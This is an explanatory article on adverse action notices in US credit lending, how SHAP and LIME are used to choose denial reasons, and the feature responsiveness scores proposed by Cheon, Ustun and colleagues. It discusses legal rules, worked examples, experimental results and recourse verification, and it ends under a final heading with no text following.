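# Berk Ustun on feature responsiveness scores and adverse action explanations

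## Credit denial notices and how lenders choose the reasons

When a lender in the United States denies an application for credit, federal law entitles the applicant to know why. The lender sends an adverse action notice, which states either the reasons or the applicant's right to ask for them. Many lenders now decide with a machine learning model, which uses features (items of information about the applicant, such as income or age) to predict whether the applicant will repay. To explain a denial in a few short phrases, lenders commonly score how much each feature contributed to the prediction and list the features with the highest scores.

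Feature responsiveness scores are another way to choose the reasons. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2025) found that the usual lists often name features that would not reverse the denial if changed. They proposed ranking each feature by the share of allowed changes to it that would lead to approval. They first posted the paper in October 2024, presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025, and revised it that December.

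Berk Ustun of UC San Diego, the last-named author, has worked on recourse, a person's ability to get the decision they want by changing features they can change. His 2019 paper with Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu, *Actionable recourse in linear classification*, dealt with recourse in linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a cutoff. A 2024 paper with Avni Kothari and others dealt with how to verify whether a person has any recourse.

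### What the law requires

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974, and the Federal Reserve wrote Regulation B to implement it. In 2011, responsibility for the regulation passed to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which reissued the text with mostly technical changes.

Under the Act, a lender can either send applicants the reasons for a denial automatically or tell them that they have a right to request the reasons, according to a Federal Reserve notice in the Federal Register (2011). If the lender chooses the second option, the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to answer. Section 1002.9(b)(2) of Regulation B requires the statement to be specific and to give the principal reasons for the denial. A lender cannot simply reply that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or fell short of the lender's internal standards.

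Under the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons "must relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender uses a credit scoring system, "no factor that was a principal reason for adverse action may be excluded". The interpretation makes no exception for factors that would puzzle the applicant or that the applicant can do nothing about. Its example is "age of automobile", which the lender must disclose even if its link to creditworthiness is unclear.

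Regulation B doesn't set a number of reasons, but the familiar list of four comes from its interpretation, which advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The regulation also doesn't define how much influence a factor must have to count as principal. This hardly matters with a short scorecard, but when several hundred features contribute to a prediction, the lender has to choose a cutoff. Both the advice about brevity and the ban on omissions apply to that choice.

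A lender also does not have to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant. It can list "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires lenders that use a credit score to disclose the key factors that lowered it, but under the CFPB's interpretation, those factors do not substitute for the lender's own reasons.

### Picking reasons from a score

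A lender can derive reasons from a credit score in more than one sensible way. The Federal Reserve addressed this in a 1982 interpretation, 35 years before the appearance of SHAP, now the best-known tool for the job. It was considering scorecards that add up points for each factor. The current interpretation describes two acceptable methods, both of which compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average. The average is taken either over all applicants or over those whose total was at or slightly above the passing mark. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average.

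An invented scorecard with three factors shows that the choice of comparison group can change the answer:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the passing mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit in use | 15 | 40 | 25 | 35 | 20 |
| Time in current job | 20 | 30 | 10 | 42 | 22 |
| Income | 30 | 35 | 5 | 38 | 8 |

The main reason is credit in use when the applicant is compared with those who barely passed, but time in the current job when the comparison is with all applicants. On a scorecard with a dozen factors, the choice of comparison group determines which factors are listed. Both lists are lawful. The interpretation also allows any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either comparison, but it includes no test of similarity.

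### Where the rules stand in late 2026

CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with notices for decisions based on complex algorithms. It reminded lenders that they must validate the accuracy of any method they use to produce the reasons, especially if the method only approximates the underlying model. Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of the sample notice forms. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

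The withdrawal removed the agency's commentary on the rule but did not change the rule itself. A lender still has to report the factors it actually used, whether it assessed the applicant with a scorecard or a neural network. Under the notes to Regulation B's sample forms, a lender still does not comply if it checks a reason on the printed list that was not the real one.

The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026 but did not change the notice rule in section 1002.9 or the interpretation of that section. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on April 22, ended liability under the Act for disparate impact, where a neutral policy falls more heavily on a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted credit programs aimed at particular groups. The rule took effect on July 21, as the law firm Cooley noted in *CFPB Finalizes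 Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two organizations sued on October 29 to challenge the changes, so the anti-discrimination provisions may change again.

In November the advocacy group Better Markets complained that new AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, does not address models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). A Colorado law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 goes further than the federal rule by requiring banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and to give them a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). That should help people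 with errors in their files, but it would not tell applicants with accurate files what to change.

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act is broader. It gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of the decision. It covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including assessing a person's creditworthiness. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. Its practical effect is hard to judge because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules on high-risk systems, including the rules that classify them.

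### What the notices are for

Cheon and colleagues describe three purposes of adverse action notices. A notice can expose discrimination by showing that a protected characteristic influenced the prediction. It can let applicants correct errors by showing that the lender relied on wrong information. It can also support recourse by showing how the applicant could get approved in future.

These purposes call for different lists. Suppose a model rejects a 65-year-old woman mainly because of her age and a late payment on her record. Regulation B permits a scoring system to use age only if it does not count an elderly applicant's age against her, so "age" on the notice would be valuable evidence of a violation. "Late payment" would alert her to an error if she had paid on time. But if the record is right and she wants a loan next year, she can't act on either entry. A list that replaced both with,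 say, her savings might help her more in getting the loan but make a violation or an error harder to detect.

It is debatable how strongly the law supports recourse. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* describes ECOA notices as a way to make underwriting transparent and protect applicants. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a study with the nonprofit FinRegLab, Blattner and Spiess (2023) trace the requirements to efforts to prohibit discrimination, correct credit reports and educate consumers about their finances. They write that helping rejected applicants win approval later has become a more prominent goal in recent discussion. Lenders are allowed to write "length of residence" with no further detail, which fits that history, since a rule intended mainly for recourse would surely require them to state at least the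 direction of the problem. It is reasonable to want recourse from a notice, but Regulation B does not require lenders to provide it.

### How SHAP and LIME score features

Lenders can read each factor's contribution directly from a scorecard, but not from a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, because the effect of one feature in these models depends on the values of the others. Feature attribution methods instead assign each feature a number that represents its contribution to the model's prediction for a particular applicant.

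SHAP starts from a baseline, usually the model's average prediction over some reference group, and divides the gap between that baseline and the applicant's prediction among the features. It borrows the rule for the division from Shapley values, a method in game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. Take an invented model with two features that puts the average applicant's risk of default at 10% and this applicant's at 30%. There are 20 percentage points to divide, and the calculation goes as follows:

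1. Put in the applicant's income and leave credit use unknown, averaging over the values it takes in the reference group. Say the predicted risk is 16%. Income has added 6 points, and putting in credit use afterwards adds the remaining 14.
2. Reverse the order. With credit use alone the predicted risk is, say, 20%. Credit use has added 10 points, and income then adds the other 10.
3. Average over the two orders. Income gets (6 + 10) / 2 = 8 points and credit use gets (14 + 10) / 2 = 12.

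The scores always sum to the gap, which here is 8 + 12 = 20. With *d* features there are *d* factorial possible orders, which is more than three million for ten features, so software approximates the average.

On a scorecard that only adds up points, a factor's SHAP score is the applicant's points minus the reference group's average, which is the shortfall in the table above with its sign reversed. The Federal Reserve's methods are therefore a special case of SHAP, and its two comparison groups are two choices of baseline. Lenders can fairly argue from this that SHAP is the kind of method the interpretation accepts, at least for simple models.

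LIME generates artificial applicants by varying the real applicant's features and runs the lender's model on each. It then fits a simple model, typically linear, to the results, giving more weight to the artificial applicants that most resemble the real one. The simple model's coefficients serve as the feature scores. LIME therefore explains an approximation of the lender's model for applicants similar to the real one, and it includes a measure of how good the approximation is.

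### From scores to the printed notice

The lender next ranks the features. If the model predicts default, the natural choices are the features with the largest positive scores, because they raised the predicted risk the most. Ranking by absolute size can also select features that counted in the applicant's favor. When Blattner and Spiess tested commercial and open-source tools, the ones that most reliably identified features related to a denial all used a version of SHAP and took the largest positive values. Tools that used absolute SHAP values or a version of LIME did well on simple models but had difficulty with complex ones.

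The lender then translates the top features into reason codes, which are standard phrases such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", one of the samples in Regulation B. Software often does this automatically, using a mapping that the lender's staff have drawn up. Lenders tend to group related features first, so one phrase might cover both average and maximum credit use over the past year. Grouping makes the notice easier to read but discards information, and it discards more when the model has more features. The full data set in the FinRegLab study had 652 features, and a notice has room for about four reasons.

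Cheon and colleagues write that companies typically generate their explanations in this way, and they cite the FinRegLab study as evidence that attribution methods are popular. That study most directly documents the market for tools. Seven technology companies took part, and five completed the task of naming four drivers of the denial for each of 3,000 rejected applicants. Three of the five took the four largest positive SHAP values. Blattner and Spiess also interviewed lenders, who described complex processes that mix analysis with judgment and combine the model's output with separate decision rules, such as an automatic refusal after a bankruptcy.

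This makes it very plausible that lenders use attribution scores to choose the reasons in many real notices, but it does not establish how many. The companies in the study did not map their results to reason codes, and Cheon and colleagues built their own explanations from public data sets, so neither team examined letters that lenders had sent.

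## Why the most important features may not change the decision

An applicant who wants approval next time needs to know which change would raise the prediction above the lender's cutoff. Changing the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores may not be enough, even on a very simple scorecard.

### A scorecard with four factors

Take an invented lender that approves anyone with at least 2 points. Applicants get 3 points for having no late payments, 1.5 for low credit use, 1 for savings and 2 for a guarantor, someone who promises to repay the loan if the borrower doesn't. One applicant has none of these and scores 0. Each SHAP score is the applicant's points minus the average, so a negative score counts against the applicant:

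| Factor | Points | Share of applicants who have it | SHAP score | New total if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No late payments | 3 | 0.8 | -2.4 | Cannot change |
| Low credit use | 1.5 | 0.5 | -0.75 | 1.5 (denied) |
| Savings | 1 | 0.5 | -0.5 | 1 (denied) |
| Guarantor | 2 | 0.1 | -0.2 | 2 (approved) |

A notice with three reasons would accurately list late payments, credit use and savings. But the applicant cannot undo past late payments, and neither lower credit use nor new savings would reach 2 points alone. Finding a guarantor is the only single change that would bring approval, but the notice omits it. Having a guarantor ranks last because only one applicant in ten has one, so lacking one hardly sets this applicant apart from the average.

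The list has some use because low credit use and savings together would give 2.5 points. But the applicant would have to guess that both are necessary and that the late payments don't rule out approval.

Cheon and colleagues call a feature responsive if the applicant would be approved after at least one allowed change to it, without choosing to change any other feature. They use the term "reasons without recourse" for stated reasons that give the applicant no way to change the decision. In one case from their experiments, an XGBoost model (a large collection of decision trees) turned down a loan applicant. None of the four features with the largest SHAP scores (a history of late payments, credit use, age and number of dependents) was responsive. Monthly income and having multiple credit lines were responsive but ranked lower.

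### Scores and cutoffs

Neither late payments nor credit use on the scorecard gives the applicant a way to reverse the decision, because late payments are immutable and the possible change in credit use is too small to cross the cutoff. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) had already traced the problem with features like credit use to the difference between a prediction and the decision that a lender bases on it, since a feature can change the prediction a lot without affecting the decision.

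Their simplest example has three features, A, B and C, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. The score is A + B + 10AC + 10BC, and the decision is "yes" if the score is at least 1. With all three features present, the score is 22. SHAP assigns 6 points each to A and B and 10 to C, so C looks the most important. Yet removing C leaves a score of 2, which is still a "yes". C never affects the decision, because the score is always at least 1 if A or B is present and always 0 if both are absent.

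Running SHAP on the yes-or-no decision instead of the score correctly gives C zero, but it doesn't show whether removing one feature is enough to reverse the decision. A and B get 0.5 each under the original rule, where both must be removed to reverse it. Fernández-Loría and colleagues found that A and B also get 0.5 each if the score is A times B, where removing either one reverses the decision.

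The same thing happened with real loan data from the lending platform Lending Club. The team trained a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, in this case the risk of default. Their simulated lender rejected anyone whose predicted risk was above 23%. For one rejected applicant, they limited SHAP to loan amount and annual income, the two features they assumed a customer could change. Each feature got a score of 0.5, and changing either one to its average value would have gotten the applicant approved. When they made the cutoff 2.5 percentage points stricter, the applicant needed both changes, but the scores stayed at 0.5.

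Their data also partly support SHAP. Loan amount had the highest SHAP score for all four rejected loans they compared. In the two cases they worked through in full, reducing the loan amount to the average was enough for approval. Features with high SHAP scores often matter to the decision, but not always.

### The choice of baseline

The guarantor ranks last on the invented scorecard when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but it would rank first if the lender compared the applicant with people who barely passed. Those people scored exactly 2, which on this scorecard requires having a guarantor and nothing else. The applicant falls 2 points short of them on the guarantor and does not fall short on any other factor.

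Some recent methods use approved applicants as the baseline. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) analyzes a procedure by Nair and colleagues that divides the gap between the applicant's score and an approved profile's score among groups of related features. This comparison is closer to what the applicant wants to know, but the lender still has to choose which approved profile to use. According to *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), the contributions can add up exactly to the gap even if the lender chose an inappropriate reference profile.

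On a scorecard, changing the baseline only reorders the factors. In more flexible models, a SHAP score may carry no information about what would happen if the applicant changed the feature. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for any method with two properties that SHAP has. First, the scores add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline. Second, if a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect.

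The proof constructs two models with the same SHAP score for income. In one, the chance of approval rises with income for people similar to the applicant, and in the other it falls. This is possible for any score if the type of model is flexible enough, because one can change each model's predictions far from the applicant until it has that score. Someone who sees only the score can't tell which of these models the lender has.

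Bilodeau and colleagues express this using a test that decides between two possible behaviors based on the score. Sensitivity is how reliably the test detects a behavior that is present, and specificity is how reliably it rules out one that is absent. In the worst case over all models, the two add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin toss.

A worst-case result may not apply to the models that lenders train, so the team also ran experiments. They trained small neural networks on five tabular data sets, including one on credit approval, and tested how well attribution scores indicated whether raising a feature was better than lowering it. SHAP was about as accurate as random guessing in almost all cases. LIME, which is based only on the model's behavior near the applicant, sometimes did much better.

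The theorem does not apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods recover each feature's effect correctly, so it can't explain the failures that Cheon and colleagues found with logistic regression. Those failures must come from immutable features, changes that fall short of the cutoff, the way averages affect the ranking, or predictions that the applicant cannot change.

### Predictions that no change can alter

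A prediction is fixed if no allowed change can alter it, even a change to several features at once. Cheon and colleagues illustrate this in the conference version of their paper with a model that predicts repayment from two facts about 160 people:

| Aged 60 or over | Savings of 60,000 or more | Did not repay | Repaid | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 40 | 10 | Deny |
| No | Yes | 10 | 30 | Approve |
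| Yes | No | 20 | 10 | Deny |
| Yes | Yes | 30 | 10 | Deny |

The most accurate model predicts the majority outcome in each row. A 62-year-old without savings can save 60,000, but this moves her from the third row to the fourth, where the model still denies her. She cannot become younger, so she cannot change the prediction. Of the 60 people who repaid, 20 are aged 60 or over, and a lender using this model would never approve any of them.

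SHAP gives no sign of this. The model approves 40 of the 160 people, or 25%, and gives the 62-year-old no chance, so there are 25 percentage points to divide. Age and savings each get half. A notice that listed both would suggest that she could get the loan by saving more. (The December 2025 revision uses a retirement account instead of savings and has different counts, but people aged 60 or over again have fixed predictions.)

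### The lending experiment

To find out how common these failures are, Cheon and colleagues trained three types of model on each of three public data sets. The first data set, from the credit scoring company FICO, covers 5,842 applications for home equity loans, which use the borrower's home as collateral. The German credit data cover 1,000 applicants, and Give Me Some Credit, from a competition on the data science site Kaggle, covers 120,268 borrowers. The models were a logistic regression, an XGBoost model and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

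For each person a model denied, Ustun and his colleagues listed the four features with the highest SHAP scores and the four with the highest LIME scores. They then worked out every set of feature values the person could reach, to check whether any listed feature was responsive. They also tried versions of SHAP and LIME that skip features nobody can change. The results below are the same in the conference version and the December 2025 revision. All figures are percentages of the people denied, and the last three columns give the share of lists with no responsive feature.

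| Data and model | Fixed prediction | One change is enough | SHAP | LIME | SHAP, changeable features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO, logistic regression | 22.2 | 41.0 | 77.3 | 92.7 | 70.3 |
| FICO, random forest | 31.3 | 31.7 | 78.2 | 86.5 | 76.7 |
| FICO, XGBoost | 53.1 | 25.3 | 82.3 | 93.2 | 79.6 |
| German, logistic regression | 7.4 | 74.2 | 100.0 | 91.7 | 65.1 |
| German, random forest | 28.6 | 48.0 | 89.1 | 100.0 | 64.6 |
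| German, XGBoost | 11.8 | 68.2 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 67.3 |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 15.6 | 72.4 | 46.8 | 65.5 | 33.1 |
| Give Me Some Credit, random forest | 0.2 | 93.2 | 26.8 | 56.5 | 21.0 |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 11.5 | 76.0 | 43.3 | 41.8 | 30.6 |

The remaining applicants could succeed only by changing several features together. With logistic regression on the FICO data, they made up 36.8% of those denied.

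Dropping immutable features helped in every case, but only partly. It made little difference on the FICO data, where 31 of the 43 features were changeable, and the most difference on the German data, where only 9 of 36 were. Even on the German data, about two thirds of the SHAP lists had no responsive feature, because a feature that people can change in principle may not lead to approval for a particular applicant.

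The share of fixed predictions also varied widely between models that were about equally accurate. On the FICO data, all three models scored between 0.785 and 0.790 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks applicants, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But XGBoost gave fixed predictions to 53.1% of the people it denied, compared with 22.2% for logistic regression. A lender who compared the models only on accuracy would not see this difference.

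### How much of the failure comes from the lists

For logistic regression on the FICO data, 77.3% of SHAP lists contained no responsive feature. But 59.0% of the people denied had no responsive feature, so no method could have listed one for them. For another 18.3%, responsive features existed but SHAP listed none of them. About three quarters of the lists without a responsive feature therefore reflect the model and the applicants' circumstances rather than how SHAP ranks features.

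It is fairer to judge the lists on the 41.0% of applicants who could succeed with one change. SHAP listed a responsive feature for about 55% of them (22.7 / 41.0) and LIME for about 18% (7.3 / 41.0). With immutable features removed, SHAP's rate rises to about 72%. This is still poor for applicants who were one change away from approval, especially when each list had room for four features, but it is much less dramatic than the finding that SHAP listed no responsive feature for 77.3% of all applicants.

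Counting only people who had a responsive feature also changes the comparison between models. On the FICO data, 82.3% of SHAP lists for XGBoost lacked a responsive feature, a higher share than for logistic regression. But fewer people had one to list under XGBoost, and SHAP listed one for about 70% of those who did. On Give Me Some Credit, that rate was between 73% and 79% for all three models. The worst result by this measure was for logistic regression on the German data. Nearly three quarters of the people denied could have succeeded with one change, and SHAP did not list a responsive feature for any of them.

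The experiment also counts a list of features as helpful only if changing one of them alone would bring approval. On the invented scorecard, a list with credit use and savings would fail, even though changing both brings approval. The published tables don't show how often changing the listed features together would have worked, which matters for the 36.8% who needed to change several.

Lists made from responsiveness scores always contained only responsive features, because the method lists a feature only if it passes the test that the experiment applies. The share of people who got a list and the length of those lists are more informative. With logistic regression on the FICO data, 41.0% of those denied got a list, with 2.3 features on average. The short lists also help explain why almost no SHAP list was fully responsive, since SHAP lists always had four features and many applicants had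 fewer than four responsive ones.

### Old data and simulated lenders

The German data date from 1994, Give Me Some Credit from 2011 and the FICO data from 2018. Cheon and colleagues dropped records with missing values, which reduced the FICO data from 10,459 applications to 5,842. Give Me Some Credit covers people who already had loans, so the "denied applicants" are borrowers whom the team's model would have turned down. The German data cover only 1,000 people, so each percentage for that set is based on about 200 denials.

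The results also depend on which features the team treated as changeable. They aimed to rule out only changes that are indisputably impossible. Real applicants may face further obstacles, so this choice may make the models look better than they would in practice. But for the German data, they classed the loan's amount and length as immutable, although an applicant can often ask for a smaller loan. Fernández-Loría and colleagues treated loan amount as one of the few things a customer could change. If those features counted as changeable, the German results for SHAP might look considerably better.

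The team split numerical features into yes-or-no indicators so that they could check every possible change. In the Give Me Some Credit dataset, monthly income became three features (at least 3,000, at least 5,000 and at least 10,000) and credit use became five. A real notice would mention income once, but splitting it could lower its rank by spreading its contribution over three features, or could make it appear several times on the list.

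It's hard to know which effect was larger, but how a feature is represented can affect its rank. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept a model fixed and grouped age into 12 bands before running SHAP. For one person, age fell from first place to fifth, which would remove it from a list of four. Lenders can't undo the split by adding up the indicators' scores because, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* explains, a group's Shapley value does not in general equal the sum of its members' values.

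In a separate study of how far and in which direction features have to change, Cheon and colleagues also trained XGBoost on a version of Give Me Some Credit that kept income and credit use as ordinary numbers. In this study, 72% of SHAP lists had no responsive feature, compared with 43.3% in the main experiment. They had also altered some of the rules about which changes were possible, so the encoding may not account for the whole difference. Still, a gap this large on the same data suggests that none of the percentages would be the same for another model.

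The SHAP lists may also differ from those that lenders produce. In their supplementary plots, Cheon and colleagues rank features by the absolute size of their scores, unlike the best tools in the FinRegLab study. If they built the lists in the same way, the lists included some features that counted in the applicant's favor, which are unlikely to be responsive.

No lender supplied a model, a cutoff or a set of reason codes for the experiment. The cutoff matters because it determines how far each applicant is from approval. The team's models rejected more than half of the FICO applicants but only about a quarter of those in Give Me Some Credit. A lender using the same model with a stricter cutoff would reject more applicants, and some would need two changes to be approved instead of one.

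## How responsiveness scores are defined and computed

A feature's responsiveness score is the share of allowed changes to it that would lead to approval. To calculate it, Cheon and colleagues work out which versions of the applicant those changes could produce, then run the lender's model on each one.

### An applicant with three loans

In an example from the conference version of their paper, a model denies an applicant who is 24 and has three loans and no guarantor. The applicant can pay off loans or find a guarantor, but cannot choose to change age:

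| Feature | Allowed changes | Predictions after each change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of loans | Two, one or none | Denied, approved, approved | 2/3 |
| Guarantor | Find one | Approved | 1 |
| Age | None | None | 0 |

A notice based on these scores would list the guarantor first and the loans second, and would leave out age.

An intervention is a change that the applicant chooses to make to one feature. It can have downstream effects on other features. In the German credit data, for example, each extra year at the same address also makes the applicant a year older. If x stands for the applicant's current features, v for the intervention and z(v) for its downstream effects, the applicant ends up at

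x′ = x + v + z(v)

All the points that the applicant can get to by intervening on feature j form the reachable set for that feature, Rⱼ(x). The score is

μⱼ(x) = (number of points in Rⱼ(x) that the model approves) / (number of points in Rⱼ(x))

If the feature can take infinitely many values, the score is the probability that the model approves a point drawn uniformly at random from the set. The set excludes the applicant's current position, because an intervention has to change something. If it were included, the loans would score 2/4.

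The model's prediction includes downstream effects, so five more years at an address may help less than expected if the model also penalizes being five years older. Age itself still scores zero because the applicant did not choose to change it.

### Which changes are allowed

The reachable set depends on the actionability constraints. Cheon and colleagues give examples of six types:

| Type | Example |
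|---|---|
| Immutability | Age cannot change by choice |
| Monotonicity | "Has made a recent payment" can go from no to yes, but not back |
| Integrality | The number of late payments is a whole number, at most 12 |
| Valid encoding | Housing is exactly one of "own", "rent" and "other" |
| Logical implication | Someone without a savings account has a savings balance of zero |
| Causal implication | A longer account history comes with a matching increase in age |

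The first three types each restrict a single feature, while the others link several features. Experts can state any of these rules in ordinary language and then translate them into equations or inequalities that a computer can check.

The rules that link features greatly affect how many people seem to have recourse. In *Prediction Without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) tested a logistic regression on the FICO data. When they enforced only monotonicity and integrality, about 99% of the people denied seemed to have recourse, compared with 77.8% under all the constraints.

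### Listing or sampling the reachable points

If the feature and everything it affects are discrete, software can list the whole reachable set using integer programming, a method for solving optimization problems with whole-number choices:

1. Pick a possible new value for the feature.
2. Find the smallest total change to the applicant that includes this value and satisfies every constraint.
3. Record the result, add a constraint that rules it out, and solve the problem again. Continue until no solution is left.
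4. Move on to the next value.

The third step is necessary because one intervention can lead to several points. For example, the Give Me Some Credit data has three yes-or-no features for whether income is at least 3,000, 5,000 and 10,000. If someone earning 2,000 switches the first feature to "yes", their new income could fall into any of the three bands. If the model approves only incomes of 5,000 or more, the first feature scores 2/3.

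Continuous features have too many values to list, so Cheon and colleagues use rejection sampling. The software draws a random change within the feature's own limits, adds changes to any linked features, and checks the result against the joint constraints. It discards impossible combinations and continues until it has enough valid points. The estimated score is the share of these points that the model approves.

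Listing the points and sampling them can give different scores, although the paper describes the sample as uniform. When the linked features are discrete, the sampler first picks a new value at random and then picks one of the points that value leads to. Suppose there are two possible values. One leads to a single point, which the model approves, and the other leads to three points, which it denies. Listing the points gives a score of 1/4, but the sampled score will approach 1/2. The difference disappears if every value leads to the same number of points.

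Neither procedure uses the model to build the reachable set. The lender only submits the finished points to the model and records the predictions, so the method works equally well for a scorecard and for a neural network whose inner workings a vendor keeps secret. The lender can also reuse the same points to compare several models. The main drawback is the number of predictions required. In their study with continuous features, Cheon and colleagues sampled 500 points per changeable feature for each of 23,459 people, which required about 11.7 million predictions per feature.

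### When a sample contains no approvals

A single approval in the sample proves that the feature is responsive, but a lack of approvals doesn't prove that it is unresponsive, because the sampler may have missed the points that would be approved.

According to the paper's table of sample sizes, a margin of 0.01 at 99% confidence requires at least 461 sampled points when none of them leads to approval. This number is about right, because if 1% of the reachable points lead to approval, the chance that 461 random points all miss them is 0.99 to the power of 461, or about 1%. But if only 0.1% lead to approval, the chance of missing them all is about 63%.

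The paper uses the Agresti–Coull interval, which shifts the estimate away from zero to allow for missed successes. With 461 failures, the interval is centered on about 0.007 and extends to about 0.017, so the margin doesn't mean that the true score is below 0.01. The direct calculation does support a limit of 0.01 for this sample size.

Estimating a score near one half to the same precision takes far more points (16,581, according to the paper). A lender that only wants to rank features could accept a wider margin of error, unless two features had similar scores.

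### Finding fixed predictions

If all of an applicant's scores are truly zero, the prediction may be fixed, or the applicant may need to change several features at once. On the invented four-factor scorecard, an applicant who could not find a guarantor would have all zero scores but could still succeed by making two changes together.

Telling these cases apart requires the reachable set for all features together. Kothari and colleagues call this task recourse verification. Their method returns "yes" if the model approves any reachable point and "no" if the set is complete and the model approves none of its points. It abstains if the set is incomplete and no approved point has been found.

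The full set of reachable points grows exponentially with the number of features, so Kothari and colleagues divide the features into groups with no constraints between them, list the reachable points within each group, and combine them. If three groups have ten points each, the integer program has to find only 30 points to produce all 1,000 combinations.

They also proved that one can sometimes confirm recourse without running the model on these combinations. Suppose a data set includes 1,000 people who repaid, and an applicant could change their own features to match any of 50 of these people. If the model wrongly denies fewer than 50 of the 1,000, it must approve at least one of those 50, so the applicant has recourse.

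Ordinary tools for suggesting changes are poor at this task because they are not designed to prove that no change works. Kothari and colleagues tested one such tool, DiCE, on people in the FICO data whom an XGBoost model had denied. It suggested impossible changes to 42.1% of them and found no changes for another 21.1% who had recourse.

In the same experiment, XGBoost gave fixed predictions to 22.3% of the people it denied. The figure in the responsiveness paper was 53.1%, although the two papers report identical shares for logistic regression and random forests on these data. The most likely explanation is that the teams tuned XGBoost differently. If so, a lender might be able to avoid many fixed predictions without changing its features or even its type of model.

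Recourse verification checks one person at a time, so a lender could test everyone in its training data and still deny a future applicant who has no recourse. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) instead search for confined regions, which are sets of possible feature values for which every prediction is fixed. Their method, ReVer, looks for confined "boxes", which set a lower and an upper limit on each feature. For example, a box could cover men aged 21 to 25.

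ReVer relies on Farkas' lemma, under which any system of linear inequalities with no solution has a weighted sum that gives a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1. ReVer encodes "someone in this box can get approved" as a system of inequalities, then searches for a box and a contradiction together. On a scorecard, the proof might show that the highest total anyone in the box could reach is below the cutoff.

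Lawless and colleagues applied ReVer to 155 groups in the FICO data, each defined by characteristics that people cannot change. In 37.4% of the groups, everyone in the training data had recourse, but some possible applicant did not. Some of these possible applicants may never apply, so the result measures how often recourse is not guaranteed for a whole group rather than how many people are harmed. ReVer took less than five seconds on average, but it works only for linear classifiers.

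Lenders can also try to prevent fixed predictions during training. *CERBO* (2026) presents a method for training gradient-boosted trees, the family that includes XGBoost, so that a requested share of people have recourse.

### Is the score a probability?

Cheon and colleagues describe the score as the probability of getting the desired prediction through a randomly chosen intervention. That description is correct, but applicants don't choose interventions at random, and the score gives a small raise and an enormous one the same weight.

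Suppose an applicant earns 4,000 a month and needs 6,000 for approval. If the constraints let income rise to at most 10,000, the allowed changes cover a range of 6,000, and those in the top 4,000 of that range lead to approval, so the score is 2/3. With a ceiling of 100,000, the score is 94,000 / 96,000, or about 0.98, even though the applicant needs the same raise and is no more likely to get it.

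The paper suggests loose limits for features without natural ones, and gives one billion as a possible ceiling for income. That ceiling would raise income's score to 0.999998. The choice of ceiling can also change the order of the reasons. A feature with a score of 0.9 would rank above income if income had the lowest ceiling, but below income with either of the higher ones. A score of 1 also doesn't mean that a change is easy. The applicant with three loans might find it much harder to get a guarantor than to pay off two loans.

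A feature that scores zero under the minimal constraints that Cheon and colleagues impose will also score zero under tighter ones, so the minimal constraints give an upper bound on which features are responsive. But a nonzero score can rise as the constraints tighten. If the applicant's only realistic way to earn more is a job that pays 7,000, every remaining change to income succeeds, and the score for income rises from 2/3 to 1.

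Cheon and colleagues suggest asking applicants about their limits or considering how burdensome each change would be. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) develops this kind of personalization for methods that recommend specific changes. Hard limits rule out some changes, while soft preferences make some changes count as more burdensome for that person.

Cheon and colleagues propose a cost-weighted responsiveness score meant to highlight the features that are easiest to change. The printed formula does not achieve this, because it adds up the costs of all the changes that bring approval. Suppose paying off two loans has a cost of 2 units of effort, paying off all three has a cost of 3, and finding a guarantor has a cost of 10. The loans score 2 + 3 = 5 and the guarantor scores 10, so ranking from the highest score down puts the harder option first. Ranking from the lowest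 score up puts age first, because age has no successful changes and so scores zero. This order also penalizes features that offer many ways to succeed.

Adding up 1/cost instead would give about 0.83 for the loans, 0.1 for the guarantor and 0 for age, which is the intended order. A lender could also rank responsive features by their lowest-cost successful change. Both approaches require a believable estimate of each change's cost to a particular person, which is much harder to get than a list of impossible changes.

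### Changing several features, with uncertain effects

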